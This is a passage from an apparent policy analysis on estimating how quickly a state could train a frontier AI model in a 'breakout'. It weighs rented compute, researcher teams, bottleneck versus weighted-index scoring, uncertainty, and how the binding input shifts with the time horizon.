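With a 30 percent chance of complete success and a 70 percent chance of failure, the average amount of usable compute is 240,000 H100e. But the average training time is 5.1 years, much longer than the 3.3 years that 240,000 H100e would need. The state would have either 120,000 or 520,000 H100e, so an analyst should report both outcomes along with the weighted total. A rival deciding how quickly it must be able to respond would care most about the 1.5 years that training would take with 520,000 H100e.

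These weights cover only access, so the shares for displacing current work, linking sites and adapting software still apply. If the weight for foreign-owned chips already allows for the chance that a seizure fails, the share for legal power should not discount those chips a second time.

### Rented compute in a secret breakout

The weights above are for an open breakout. In a secret one, rented chips get full weight until somebody detects the effort, because the provider has no reason to close the account. Foreign-owned chips on the state's soil get zero weight unless the state's companies can rent them, since seizing them would reveal the breakout.

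The state in the example would then have 300,000 H100e, made up of its own 100,000 and the 200,000 it rents abroad. That is more than the 240,000 in the open case, so a secret breakout would not necessarily be slower. To allow for detection, an analyst can calculate the two periods separately:

**arithmetic = achieved speed per chip × (chips usable in secret × time before detection + chips usable afterwards × time after detection)**

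Suppose rivals detect the effort after 120 days, all rentals end, and the state seizes nothing. A run of 10^27 operations would take 96 days with 300,000 H100e, so the state would finish before rivals detected it. The same run would take 290 days with only the state's own chips. A run of 10^28 operations would take almost eight years on those chips, and the rentals would shorten it by only eight months. Rented compute can therefore decide the outcome when the target is close, but it helps little with a distant one.

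How long a secret run could last depends on what cloud companies check. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but they may not know who is behind the customer or what it is training. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. The November rule requires checks on direct and indirect ownership, which should make front companies harder to use. But its exemption for recommendation systems could help hide a secret run, because a large social media company has an ordinary reason to rent many chips.

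An agreement could make it much harder to use rented chips secretly. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a rented cluster would have to be at a monitored site, so the state renting it would have to deceive inspectors in the host country as well as the cloud company. Without such inspections, an estimate for a secret breakout should count rented chips at full weight (1.0) until the assumed date of detection.

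## Measuring researchers and know-how

A state could have enough chips for a breakout and still lack people who know how to use them. Meta had plenty of chips and data, but *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the company struggled to reach the frontier partly because it lacked a critical mass of leading researchers.

### What the team has to know

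Researchers who have trained a frontier model know how to choose the data, which small test runs to trust, and when a large run is going wrong. Training also requires engineers who can keep the chips working together. Faulty chips and memory interrupted the Llama 3 run about four times a day. DeepSeek gave up training on Huawei's chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. A state that makes its chips at home also needs people who can raise the share of dies that work.

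Much of this knowledge is unpublished. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without the training code, and only four with open-source code. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much training data they used or how long training took. Papers also rarely describe failed experiments, so a newcomer has to repeat them or hire somebody who remembers them.

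The team can be small. In a June 2026 study for the Hoover Institution, Johnston and Zegart counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, 31 of whom worked on all seven. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff. These lists probably miss some of the people who run the data centres, but they suggest that a few hundred people are enough, with a core of a few dozen.

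Graduate totals are therefore a poor guide. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020 and the United States about 500,000, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Both figures are more than a thousand times the size of DeepSeek's author list. More graduates should produce more good researchers over ten years, but in a one-year breakout a state has to use the teams it already has.

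### Counting researchers

Most talent figures in the press are based on researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. The largest recent study is Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang. Its data come from OpenReview, where authors submit papers and enter their own career histories (Stan 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The 2025 conference had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced about 10,300 of them from first degree to current employer.

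Of the researchers Ma and Yang traced, 40.6 percent worked in China in 2025 and 34.2 percent in the United States. Three years earlier the shares were 27.1 and 46.4 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The Economist also found China ahead. It took a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors, and found 37 percent in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones. The two estimates may differ because Ma and Yang could trace only 40 percent of the authors, and those with complete profiles may differ from the rest.

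But researchers who publish at the conference are a biased sample of the people who could train a frontier model. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, and Chinese companies publish more about their models, while many leading American researchers work in labs that publish little. Google was the top workplace in the 2022 data, and Peking University is now, perhaps partly because Google publishes less.

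Broader counts depend even more on who qualifies. Digital Science, a data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Stanford HAI, using data from the company Zeki, counts 220,520 "top AI authors and inventors" in the United States, almost 16 times as many. Zeki includes people who have published datasets or models as well as papers, and it doesn't cover China. The Digital Science figures include students, who make up 47 percent of China's researchers and about 30 percent of the West's. Without students, China has about 2.8 researchers for every one in the United States, rather than 3.6.

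| Measure, 2025 | United States | China | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS authors by place of work (Carnegie Endowment) | 34% | 41% | – | – |
| NeurIPS authors by country of first degree (Carnegie Endowment) | 13% | 57% | – | – |
| Top researchers by country (The Economist) | 1,810 | 2,152 | 911 | 28 |
| AI authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | 220,520 | not covered | about 165,000 in ten countries | 50,460 |
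| Notable models (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 2 | none listed |

The Economist probably counted one lead author per paper, since its country figures add up to 5,763, close to the 5,823 papers at the conference. Its European figure includes Britain, Switzerland and Norway.

India is second to the United States in the Zeki data but has about 0.5 percent of The Economist's top researchers. South Korea has fewer than 6,000 authors and inventors, about an eighth of India's total, yet its developers released five notable models in 2025, more than all of Europe. The number of researchers in a country is evidently a weak guide to whether any of them have trained a large model. Lists of notable models are a better guide because they identify organisations that have trained one. OpenAI released 19 of the 2025 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. But Epoch AI, which compiles the list, includes models for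 historical importance or citations as well as capability, so a listed developer isn't necessarily near the frontier.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of middle-sized countries could build frontier AI together. They support this with the finding that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 100 are taken from Google Scholar's ranking of people who tagged themselves "machine learning", and either origin or workplace is enough to count toward the 87. Someone who left India at 22 and has worked in California ever since would therefore count. Citation rankings also favor researchers with older papers, who may never have worked on a large training run.

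### Who would return and who would leave

Published estimates of how many Chinese researchers return home range from 10 to 70 percent, mainly because they follow different people.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) tracked 100 NeurIPS authors from 2019 who had studied in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true rate of return could plausibly be between 5 and 18 percent. The Economist looked at all Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, including recent graduates who had never settled abroad, and found that 28 percent had returned by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. The Hoover study found that 70 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors had ended up in China.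 But its sample was bound to include many who had returned, because everyone in it had written papers for a Chinese company, so its figure isn't a reliable estimate for Chinese researchers abroad in general.

The lowest figure, 10 percent in six years, is the most useful for a breakout because it covers experienced people already working abroad. It amounts to less than 2 percent a year. A government could try to draw more of them home by offering more money or appealing to patriotism, but the host country could also stop them from leaving. A one-year estimate should therefore include very few of a state's nationals abroad, and a five-year estimate perhaps a tenth or more.

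Even a few returning researchers can matter because core teams are small. Yang Zhilin, one of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten researchers, founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large technology companies.

China has gained more by keeping people than by getting them back. Among NeurIPS authors with a first degree from China, 69 percent now work there, compared with 57 percent in 2022. More than half of the DeepSeek authors with known affiliations had never had one outside China. The Economist reports that no core contributor to the company's R1 model had a foreign degree, while Hoover found that only 10 of the 31 people named on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. Both may be right, because a foreign affiliation can be an internship or a visiting post, and R1 is only one of the papers.

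The United States depends much more on foreigners than China does. About 35 percent of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, roughly as many as have an American one. Among GPT-5's contributors, 15 percent had at least one Chinese degree, though the share among the researchers on that list is probably higher. If a secret American programme refused these people security clearance, it could lose between a sixth and a third of its candidates. China has few foreign researchers to lose. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, one person had made the opposite move, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

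There is little sign so far of a mass departure from the United States. In the Zeki data, the country's net gain fell from about 325 people a month at the 2022 peak to 26 a month in 2025, mostly because fewer people arrived. New arrivals have fallen 89 percent since 2017, and a proposed $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreigners, would probably reduce them further. Fewer arrivals would weaken an American effort in the 2030s much more than one in 2027. Europe looks more exposed to losing talent. In Ma and Yang's data, it kept 60 percent of its own talent, while the United States kept 89 percent. India had the largest net loss in the Zeki data, about 17 people a month.

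### Substitutes for experienced staff

**Open-weight models.** Anyone can download open-weight models and train them further. By September 2026 the best of them were six to eight months behind the leading closed models, so a state with enough chips to run one doesn't have to start from nothing. Chinese developers often publish detailed technical reports too, and a new team can learn more from these than from the weights alone. But the weights don't show how to build the next model, and most developers don't release their training code. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to block releases once open models become dangerous enough. A state would keep the copies it already had, but it could then fall further behind the frontier.

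A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (April 2026), Chan told a US congressional committee that Anthropic had attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese labs, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns, run through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. Chan thinks the campaigns are serious but don't fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese labs have produced innovations of their own.

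In an open breakout, the companies would presumably close the accounts on the first day, leaving the state with only the outputs it had already saved. Those outputs would help it approach the level of the model that produced them, but would help much less if it were trying to build a model more capable than any that exists.

**AI research labour.** AI systems can write code, plan experiments and analyse the results, which reduces the number of people a state needs. Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process their career data and had people check the results. Training a frontier model is much harder to hand over, partly because many experiments need large numbers of chips. A simple formula separates the two kinds of delay:

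**preparation time = time for research work ÷ speed-up from AI + time waiting for experiments to run**

Suppose a team needs eight months of research and four months of waiting before it can start its main training run (all figures here are invented). Without AI, preparation takes 12 months. If AI makes the research four times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, preparation takes six months.

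| | Starting number of chips | Twice as many chips |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 12 months | 10 months |
| With a fourfold speed-up from AI | 6 months | 4 months |

Twice as many chips would halve the waiting time, saving two months in both cases. That shortens preparation by a sixth without AI and by a third with it, so AI research labour can make staff less important and chips more important. The formula leaves out the chips needed to run the AI systems, but the state has to divide its compute between those systems and the experiments.

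This could favour a state with many chips and few experienced researchers, but only if it can get a strong research model. A few companies own the best ones and would cut off a state in open breakout, as they would cut off its rented chips. With a weaker open model that speeds up the work by half instead of fourfold, preparation in the example would take more than nine months. Abecassis and colleagues expect AI that matches top researchers to widen the leaders' advantage over states that rely on open models or copying. People still have to decide which results to trust, and a team that has never trained a large model may not notice when the AI is wrong.

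### A measure of the team

Because so few people are involved, analysts making a breakout estimate can look at particular teams instead of national headcounts. They can check whether a team now in the country has trained a model within a stated distance of the frontier and, if not, estimate how long it would take to assemble such a team.

A team's distance behind the leading developers is easiest to express in months. An analyst takes the best model the team has trained from scratch and finds when the leading developers first reached the same level. A model made by further training somebody else's weights shouldn't count, since it doesn't show that the team can manage the main training run. It also helps to check that the researchers are still there, because a company may keep its name after most of them have left. DeepSeek's 31 regular authors are good evidence of a stable team.

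A country's models can be further behind than its researchers' knowledge. Chan puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones but attributes much of the gap to a shortage of chips. A team that is six months behind for lack of compute might catch up quickly if its government gave it all the country's chips.

Moonshot gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build a new team. Yang founded it in 2023, and by December 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang had described its models as among the best open models in the world. Most states should expect to need longer, because Moonshot is a success story and had an experienced founder, more than a billion dollars and a large local supply of researchers. Meta's difficulties show that money and chips don't guarantee success.

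The delays below are illustrative judgements for a state that already has suitable chips.

| Best team in the country | Delay before the main run |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months behind the frontier | 0 to 3 months |
| 6 to 18 months behind | 3 to 12 months |
| Has trained only much smaller models | 1 to 2 years |
| No team with experience of large runs | 2 to 4 years |

American developers belong in the top row, and the leading Chinese ones are near the boundary between the first two rows. A state with a million H100e would need 290 days for a run of 10^28 operations, so lacking an experienced team would delay it by more than the length of the run. With 100,000 H100e the run would take almost eight years, so the state could not reach the target even with a perfect team. A state that still has to build its data centres can recruit during construction, which often takes about two years, so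 part of the time spent assembling a team may not add to the total.

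## Combining the inputs by bottleneck model or weighted index

A state's chips, electricity and researchers come in different units, so an analyst who wants a single estimate has to convert them first. A simple way is to divide what the state has by what the breakout needs:

**score = amount available ÷ amount required**

A score of 1 means the state has exactly enough of an input to reach the target in the chosen period. Under the earlier working assumptions, a run of 10^28 operations needs about 790,000 H100e to finish in a year, so a state with 400,000 scores about 0.5 for chips. The run also needs 0.4 to 0.8 gigawatts of power if the chips are efficient. Talent is harder to score, because a team half the required size may take much more than twice as long, or may never succeed.

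### Three rules and a general formula

A weighted index uses the arithmetic mean, and a bottleneck model uses the minimum. The geometric mean lies between them. With equal weights, the three formulas are:

**arithmetic mean = (chips + power + talent) ÷ 3**

**geometric mean = (chips × power × talent)^(1/3)**

**minimum = the smallest of chips, power and talent**

Economists call the minimum rule a Leontief function, and they use it when production needs its inputs in fixed proportions. The geometric mean is a case of the Cobb-Douglas function. All three rules are special cases of one formula, the constant-elasticity function:

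**score = ((chips^ρ + power^ρ + talent^ρ) ÷ 3)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay rises by 10 percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a developer uses about 20 percent more compute per researcher. If σ is zero, the developer keeps the same mix, because extra compute is useless without more researchers. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

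This example uses two invented states to show how much the rule matters. State P scores 0.9 each for chips, power and talent, while State Q scores 0.1 for chips and 3 each for power and talent.

| Elasticity | Rule | State P | State Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Arithmetic mean | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 2 | | 0.90 | 1.59 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 0.7 | | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | | 0.90 | 0.28 |
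| 0 | Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 |

State Q scores far higher than state P by the arithmetic mean and slightly higher by the geometric mean, but by the minimum, P's score is nine times Q's. The two states tie when the elasticity of substitution between inputs is about 0.95.

### Which ranking answers the breakout question

For a single training run, the minimum is the right way to combine the scores, because spare electricity can't replace missing chips. If the scores refer to a one-year target, P needs 12 ÷ 0.9 months, or a little over 13 months, and Q needs 12 ÷ 0.1 months, or ten years. Q could lose two-thirds of its researchers and most of its power stations without taking any longer.

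The arithmetic mean is also a poor guide to investment. Increasing Q's power supply by 10 percent would raise its mean score by 4.9 percent, whereas 10 percent more chips would raise it by less than 0.2 percent. A government that followed the index would therefore build power stations, which would not shorten its ten-year breakout time.

Two changes can partly correct an index. Capping every score at 1 removes the credit for surpluses and lowers Q's mean to 0.70, which puts P ahead but still makes Q look close behind. Giving chips more weight also helps, but without the cap, P overtakes Q only if chips carry over 72 percent of the total weight.

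Addition makes sense within a category of input. Nvidia and Huawei chips both supply computing power, and a gas turbine can replace a grid connection. An analyst can therefore discount each source for access and compatibility, add up the sources of each input, and then take the minimum across the inputs.

A whole economy has more room to adjust than one project. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation, models firms that each need their inputs in fixed proportions. Under some further assumptions, the firms' combined output follows a constant-elasticity function with an elasticity below 1, which allows limited substitution between inputs. A ranking of countries' general strength in AI could reasonably allow that much substitution, but a breakout estimate has less reason to, because it concerns one project.

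### From scores to dates

Scores work well for chips, which do their work at a steady rate. Many other delays are waits for something to be ready, and it is easier to estimate those directly in months. If a state can gather its inputs at the same time, the slowest sets the date:

**time in parallel = the longest of the separate times**

If each step has to wait for the one before, the times add up:

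**time in series = the sum of the separate times**

A real breakout would combine the two. The durations below are invented.

| Task | Months | Can start when |
|---|---|---|
| Build the site and its power supply | 20 | At once |
| Obtain the chips | 18 | At once |
| Install the chips | 3 | Site and chips are ready |
| Assemble the team | 12 | At once |
| Run tests and prepare data | 6 | Team is ready |
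| Main training run | 10 | Chips are installed and tests are finished |

The state finishes the site in month 20, installation in month 23 and the main run in month 33. The team finishes its tests in month 18 and then waits five months for the chips. Adding up every row would give 69 months, more than twice the true figure of 33.

This schedule assumes the team can run its tests on a smaller cluster it already has. If the tests need the new chips, they can't begin until month 23, and the breakout takes 39 months. Faster researchers would then shorten the total, although they make no difference in the first schedule.

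A state can't remove every delay by adding people or chips. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and that some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Can researchers replace compute?

More or better researchers may find ways to train the same model with less compute, though they can't make a chip faster. How much this helps depends on whether their experiments also need a lot of compute.

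*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to examine how research compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. Its first model gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. At that value, a 10 percent rise in relative pay goes with about 28 percent more compute per employee, so compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

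The second model counts experiments instead of arithmetic operations. It assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, which keep growing. Its estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

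The two results conflict because compute became much cheaper relative to pay, while models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. The labs spent a growing share of their money on compute, as buyers do when they can switch to a cheaper substitute. But if labs need experiments rather than raw compute, they spent a growing share on something whose price was rising, as buyers do when they can't do without it. The spending record fits both explanations, so we can't use it to tell which is right.

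The data are also limited, with only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute over time, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of possible frontier experiments the same in every year, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used another method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

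That line matters because below it, extra researchers can speed up progress only so far. With compute fixed and equal weights on the two inputs, the constant-elasticity function gives:

**greatest possible speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))**

With an elasticity of 0.5, research can go at most twice as fast, even with unlimited researchers. At 0.7, a published estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, the limit is about 5 times as fast. It rises to 16 times at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9, and at 1 there is no limit. A small error in the elasticity can therefore greatly change the limit.

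Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses the same function to argue that the manufacturing figure is too low for AI. AI researchers can often run small experiments to learn how large ones will behave, while factories can't do the same with their production lines. Elasticity estimates also tend to rise when economists study longer periods, since producers have time to reorganise. And if near-frontier experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, when training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, but it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, though it doesn't help much in choosing between 0.5 and 0.9.

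Forethought uses a range equivalent to elasticities of about 0.83 to 1, mainly because a speed-up limit below tenfold seems implausible after conversations with AI researchers. Views varied more among the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, who expected experiments to become a bottleneck and thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster overall. If those figures were the limits in the formula, they would correspond to elasticities of 0.5 to about 0.8.

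The geometric mean gives a middle case. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how to get its weights from budgets. A developer that got more progress from its last dollar of compute than from its last dollar of salaries would move money into compute until the two were equal, so each input's share of spending shows how much it contributes at the margin. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight on compute, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 26 percent, and doubling the compute raises it by 59 percent. These shares describe companies that can buy chips freely, and another chip is probably worth more to a state under an embargo.

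Cunningham and colleagues consider the existing estimates inconclusive and suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Since that would be expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Until somebody does one of these, an analyst should calculate research time at several elasticities, perhaps 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

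### The case against a strict bottleneck

The minimum rule treats the requirement as fixed, but a state facing a ten-year wait would try to lower it, and better algorithms are the most powerful way to do that. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability by between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 model within months while using less training compute.

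State Q could spend some time on research and then start a smaller run:

**total months = months of research + 120 ÷ reduction in compute needed**

More research means a later start but a shorter run. The table gives the combination with the shortest total for four rates of progress.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Months of research | Total months for Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 41 | 71 |
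| 3-fold | 26 | 37 |
| 10-fold | 16 | 22 |
| 60-fold | 11 | 14 |

Q's breakout time falls from ten years to between 14 months and six years, which is a serious objection to quoting the ten-year figure. But P still ranks ahead of Q, because P needs only 13 months even if it gains nothing from better algorithms.

It is doubtful that Q could match past rates of progress. The 3-fold to 60-fold estimates come from a period when many developers with large clusters learned from each other. Q would have a tenth of the required chips and might be cut off from foreign research. Algorithms also seem to improve more slowly for small models. For the first stage of training, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that, in the same research, almost all of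 a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 came from changes whose benefits grow with scale, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale.

The size of the cluster needed to discover an improvement is also uncertain, and Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats it as a central question in the debate over rapid AI progress. But Q could train large models. Its 79,000 H100e could complete 10^27 operations in a year, about twice as many as Grok 4's training used, so the 1.5-fold rate is probably too pessimistic for Q.

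AI that improves its own algorithms could make progress faster than the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the recent gain at 9 percent or less, but think it is rising. Tadepalli finds a similar acceleration in 49 percent of simulations, but that model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, which is the input Q lacks.

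A state can also use money to make up for a shortage of talent, but only slowly. The illustrative delay given earlier for a country with no experienced team was two to four years.

A larger number of weak chips can replace a few strong ones, as in Huawei's data centres, but they need more electricity for the same computing power. Suppose a state has one gigawatt available and wants 790,000 H100e. With efficient chips, its power score is between about 1.3 and 2.5. At the 2.1 kilowatts per H100e of Huawei's Horinger site, its score is only 0.6, so if it solved its chip shortage this way, power would become its binding input.

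Treating each substitution as a change in the requirement, with its own delay, is clearer than averaging the scores. The analyst can then see how long the state would need to find the better algorithm or recruit the team, and judge whether that estimate is realistic.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Each input is uncertain, so the analyst should start with ranges and combine them before choosing a central estimate. Combining the central estimates first gives a date that is too early. Suppose a state has an 80 percent chance of having enough of each of three inputs. If the chances are independent, it has only a 51 percent chance of having enough of all three.

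Tadepalli's model shows the same effect. Acceleration requires AI both to take over research tasks quickly and to become cheaper to run quickly, and the weaker condition sets the result. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times, drawing each uncertain number at random from its range. The medians for the two conditions were 1.07 and 2.01, both above the threshold of 1, but taking the weaker condition from each draw gave a median of 0.99.

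A breakout estimate can use the same method. A small version needs no computer. Give three of the tasks in the earlier schedule a low, central and high duration, all equally likely:

| Task | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the site | 14 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| Obtain the chips | 10 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| Assemble the team | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |

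With the other tasks unchanged, the 27 combinations give totals of 27 to 43 months. The median is 40 months, seven more than the total from the central durations. Only 8 of the 27 finish within 33 months. Rivals planning a response should consider those fast cases as well as the median.

With the central durations, construction is the binding input, the one that sets the date. Across all 27 combinations, however, chips set the date 11 times, construction 9 times and the team 7 times. An analyst who reported only the central case would miss that chips bind more often than construction.

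These counts assume the delays are independent. An embargo could delay chips, imported site equipment and foreign recruitment all at once. If the three durations were always low, central or high together, the median would return to 33 months. Analysts should therefore link inputs that depend on the same event, as Tadepalli does by using the same figure for research growth in both conditions.

It also helps to know which input contributes most to the uncertainty in the result. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning exactly how fast AI becomes more efficient would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an acceleration occurs. Learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24 percent. An intelligence agency could use a similar calculation for a breakout to decide whether to count chips or study construction sites next.

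The analyst can test whether the binding input is stable by shortening one task at a time. In the central schedule, finishing the site six months sooner saves only two months, because the state then has to wait for the chips. Getting both the site and the chips six months sooner saves five months, because the state then has to wait for the team. For state Q, chips would have to increase thirtyfold before power or talent became as scarce. State P, by contrast, scores 0.9 on all three inputs, so under the strict rule increasing only one would not help, and the analyst has to test increasing all three together. The analyst should also repeat these tests for each horizon.

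## How the time horizon changes which input binds

The longer the horizon, the more of a state's slower inputs arrive in time to be used.

| Horizon | Inputs that count | Inputs that arrive too late |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks to three months | Installed chips, sites with power, a team with tested code | Most chips on order, new buildings, new staff |
| One to two years | Also imported and newly made chips, new data centres, recruited researchers | New chip factories, new graduates |
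| Five years or more | Also new chip and memory factories, lithography machines, power stations, universities | Very little |

### Weeks to three months

A state with a large working site can do a lot of training in a month. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 training runs of GPT-4's size every month. That is about 4.5 × 10^27 operations a month, or nine times what Grok 4's training used. As single sites grow, a state that has one can reach more targets without adding anything.

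Over this horizon, an analyst can ignore a country's budget and its chip factories. A team without tested code could spend the whole period preparing.

### One to two years

Over one to two years, a state can also build AI data centres. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Getting electricity is often the slowest part. Carnegie Endowment (2026) modelled data centre finances and found that how soon a site gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or taxes do. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. Because companies already have such a strong reason to hurry, a government would probably save more time by waiving permits than by spending more money.

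Some equipment is scarce regardless of permitting. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* says that GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold its output beyond 2030. A government could take turbines from other domestic buyers, but a state that imports them might get none after an open breakout.

### Five years or more

New chip factories start to matter over about five years, though even the United States would be slow to build them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on more than 100 interviews, expects that bringing the chip supply chain home from Taiwan will take years. Lithography is harder still. *AI breakout time* (September 2026) says that ASML makes only about 60 EUV machines a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. ASML depends on a single company, Carl Zeiss, for the optics. A state that couldn't buy these machines would first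 have to develop its own optics and lasers.

The present chip count matters much less over five years. If a country's stock grew for five years at the 2.5-fold annual rate that Epoch AI found for global sales, its current chips would make up about 1 percent of the total. For the same reason, forecasts of Huawei's production in 2028 are little help in judging a breakout that starts now and ends within a year.

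A state trying to reach frontier AI in secret can't make much use of the slower inputs. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody could secretly build a frontier chip factory today, because these factories are too large and complex. It also finds that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, which is enough power to run the equivalent of about 10,000 H100 chips. A state that wants to stay hidden for years would have to rely mostly on chips it had concealed at the start.

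### Two states that change places

Suppose State X has one million H100e and adds none, while State Y has 200,000 and adds one million a year at a steady rate. X's stock is realistic for a single site, since Epoch AI puts SpaceX's Colossus 2 at 1.1 million H100e and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 1.0 million.

After t years, the two states have done this much computing, measured in H100e-years (the work of one H100e over one year):

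**X = 1,000,000 × t**

**Y = 200,000 × t + 1,000,000 × t² ÷ 2**

Y has as many chips as X after 0.8 years, but it is still behind in total computing because X did more in the early months. The totals are equal after 1.6 years, and from then on Y is ahead. For any two states like these:

**crossing time = 2 × (X's chips − Y's starting chips) ÷ chips Y adds per year**

At 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent use, each state has by then completed about 2 × 10^28 operations.

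| Training target | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 29 days | 90 days |
| 10^28 | 9.5 months | 13 months |
| 2 × 10^28 | 19 months | 19 months |
| 10^29 | 7.9 years | 3.8 years |

The crossing is at about 40 times the size of Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a fortyfold increase takes 2.3 years. X is therefore the more urgent concern if an agreement freezes the frontier near its present level, but Y soon becomes the stronger competitor if the frontier keeps moving. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100e within two years. Of the two, only Y would ever have that many, and it would take 2.3 years to get there.

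Y's binding input also changes with the size of the run. For a run of 10^27 operations, starting with 10 percent more chips would shorten Y's time by 4.3 percent, while adding chips 10 percent faster would shorten it by 2.6 percent. For 10^29 operations, the larger starting stock would shorten it by only 0.5 percent and the faster growth by 4.4 percent. A government trying to slow Y down should therefore look for hidden chips if the run is 10^27 operations, and restrict imports and production if it is 10^29.

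If Y's sites aren't ready and the additions start six months late, the crossing moves from 1.6 years to 2.5 years. Construction would then account for almost a year of the difference between the two states.

X has a different problem over long periods, because its chips wear out. The interruptions to Llama 3's training suggest that 9 percent of the remaining chips would fail each year. At that rate, a run of 10^28 operations would take X only 11 days longer than if none failed, but a run of 10^29 would take 14.6 years instead of 7.9.

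The length of a single run may also be limited. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI suggests that this trend could end around 2027. Suppose no run can usefully last more than six months (an invented limit). X could then never complete 10^28 operations in one run, because its chips can perform only 6.3 × 10^27 in six months. Y could wait 14 months while its stock of chips grew, then start the run and finish it after 20 months. An analyst who compares only total computing would wrongly conclude that X finishes first.

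### A follower and a paused leader

The example of X and Y leaves out what a state learns from others. Gan's model of a pause, the source of the earlier 12-month catch-up time, includes it. The leader and the follower both stop developing more capable AI, but the follower may secretly resume. Its progress each month has two parts:

**follower's progress = its own research + diffusion rate × its distance behind the leader**

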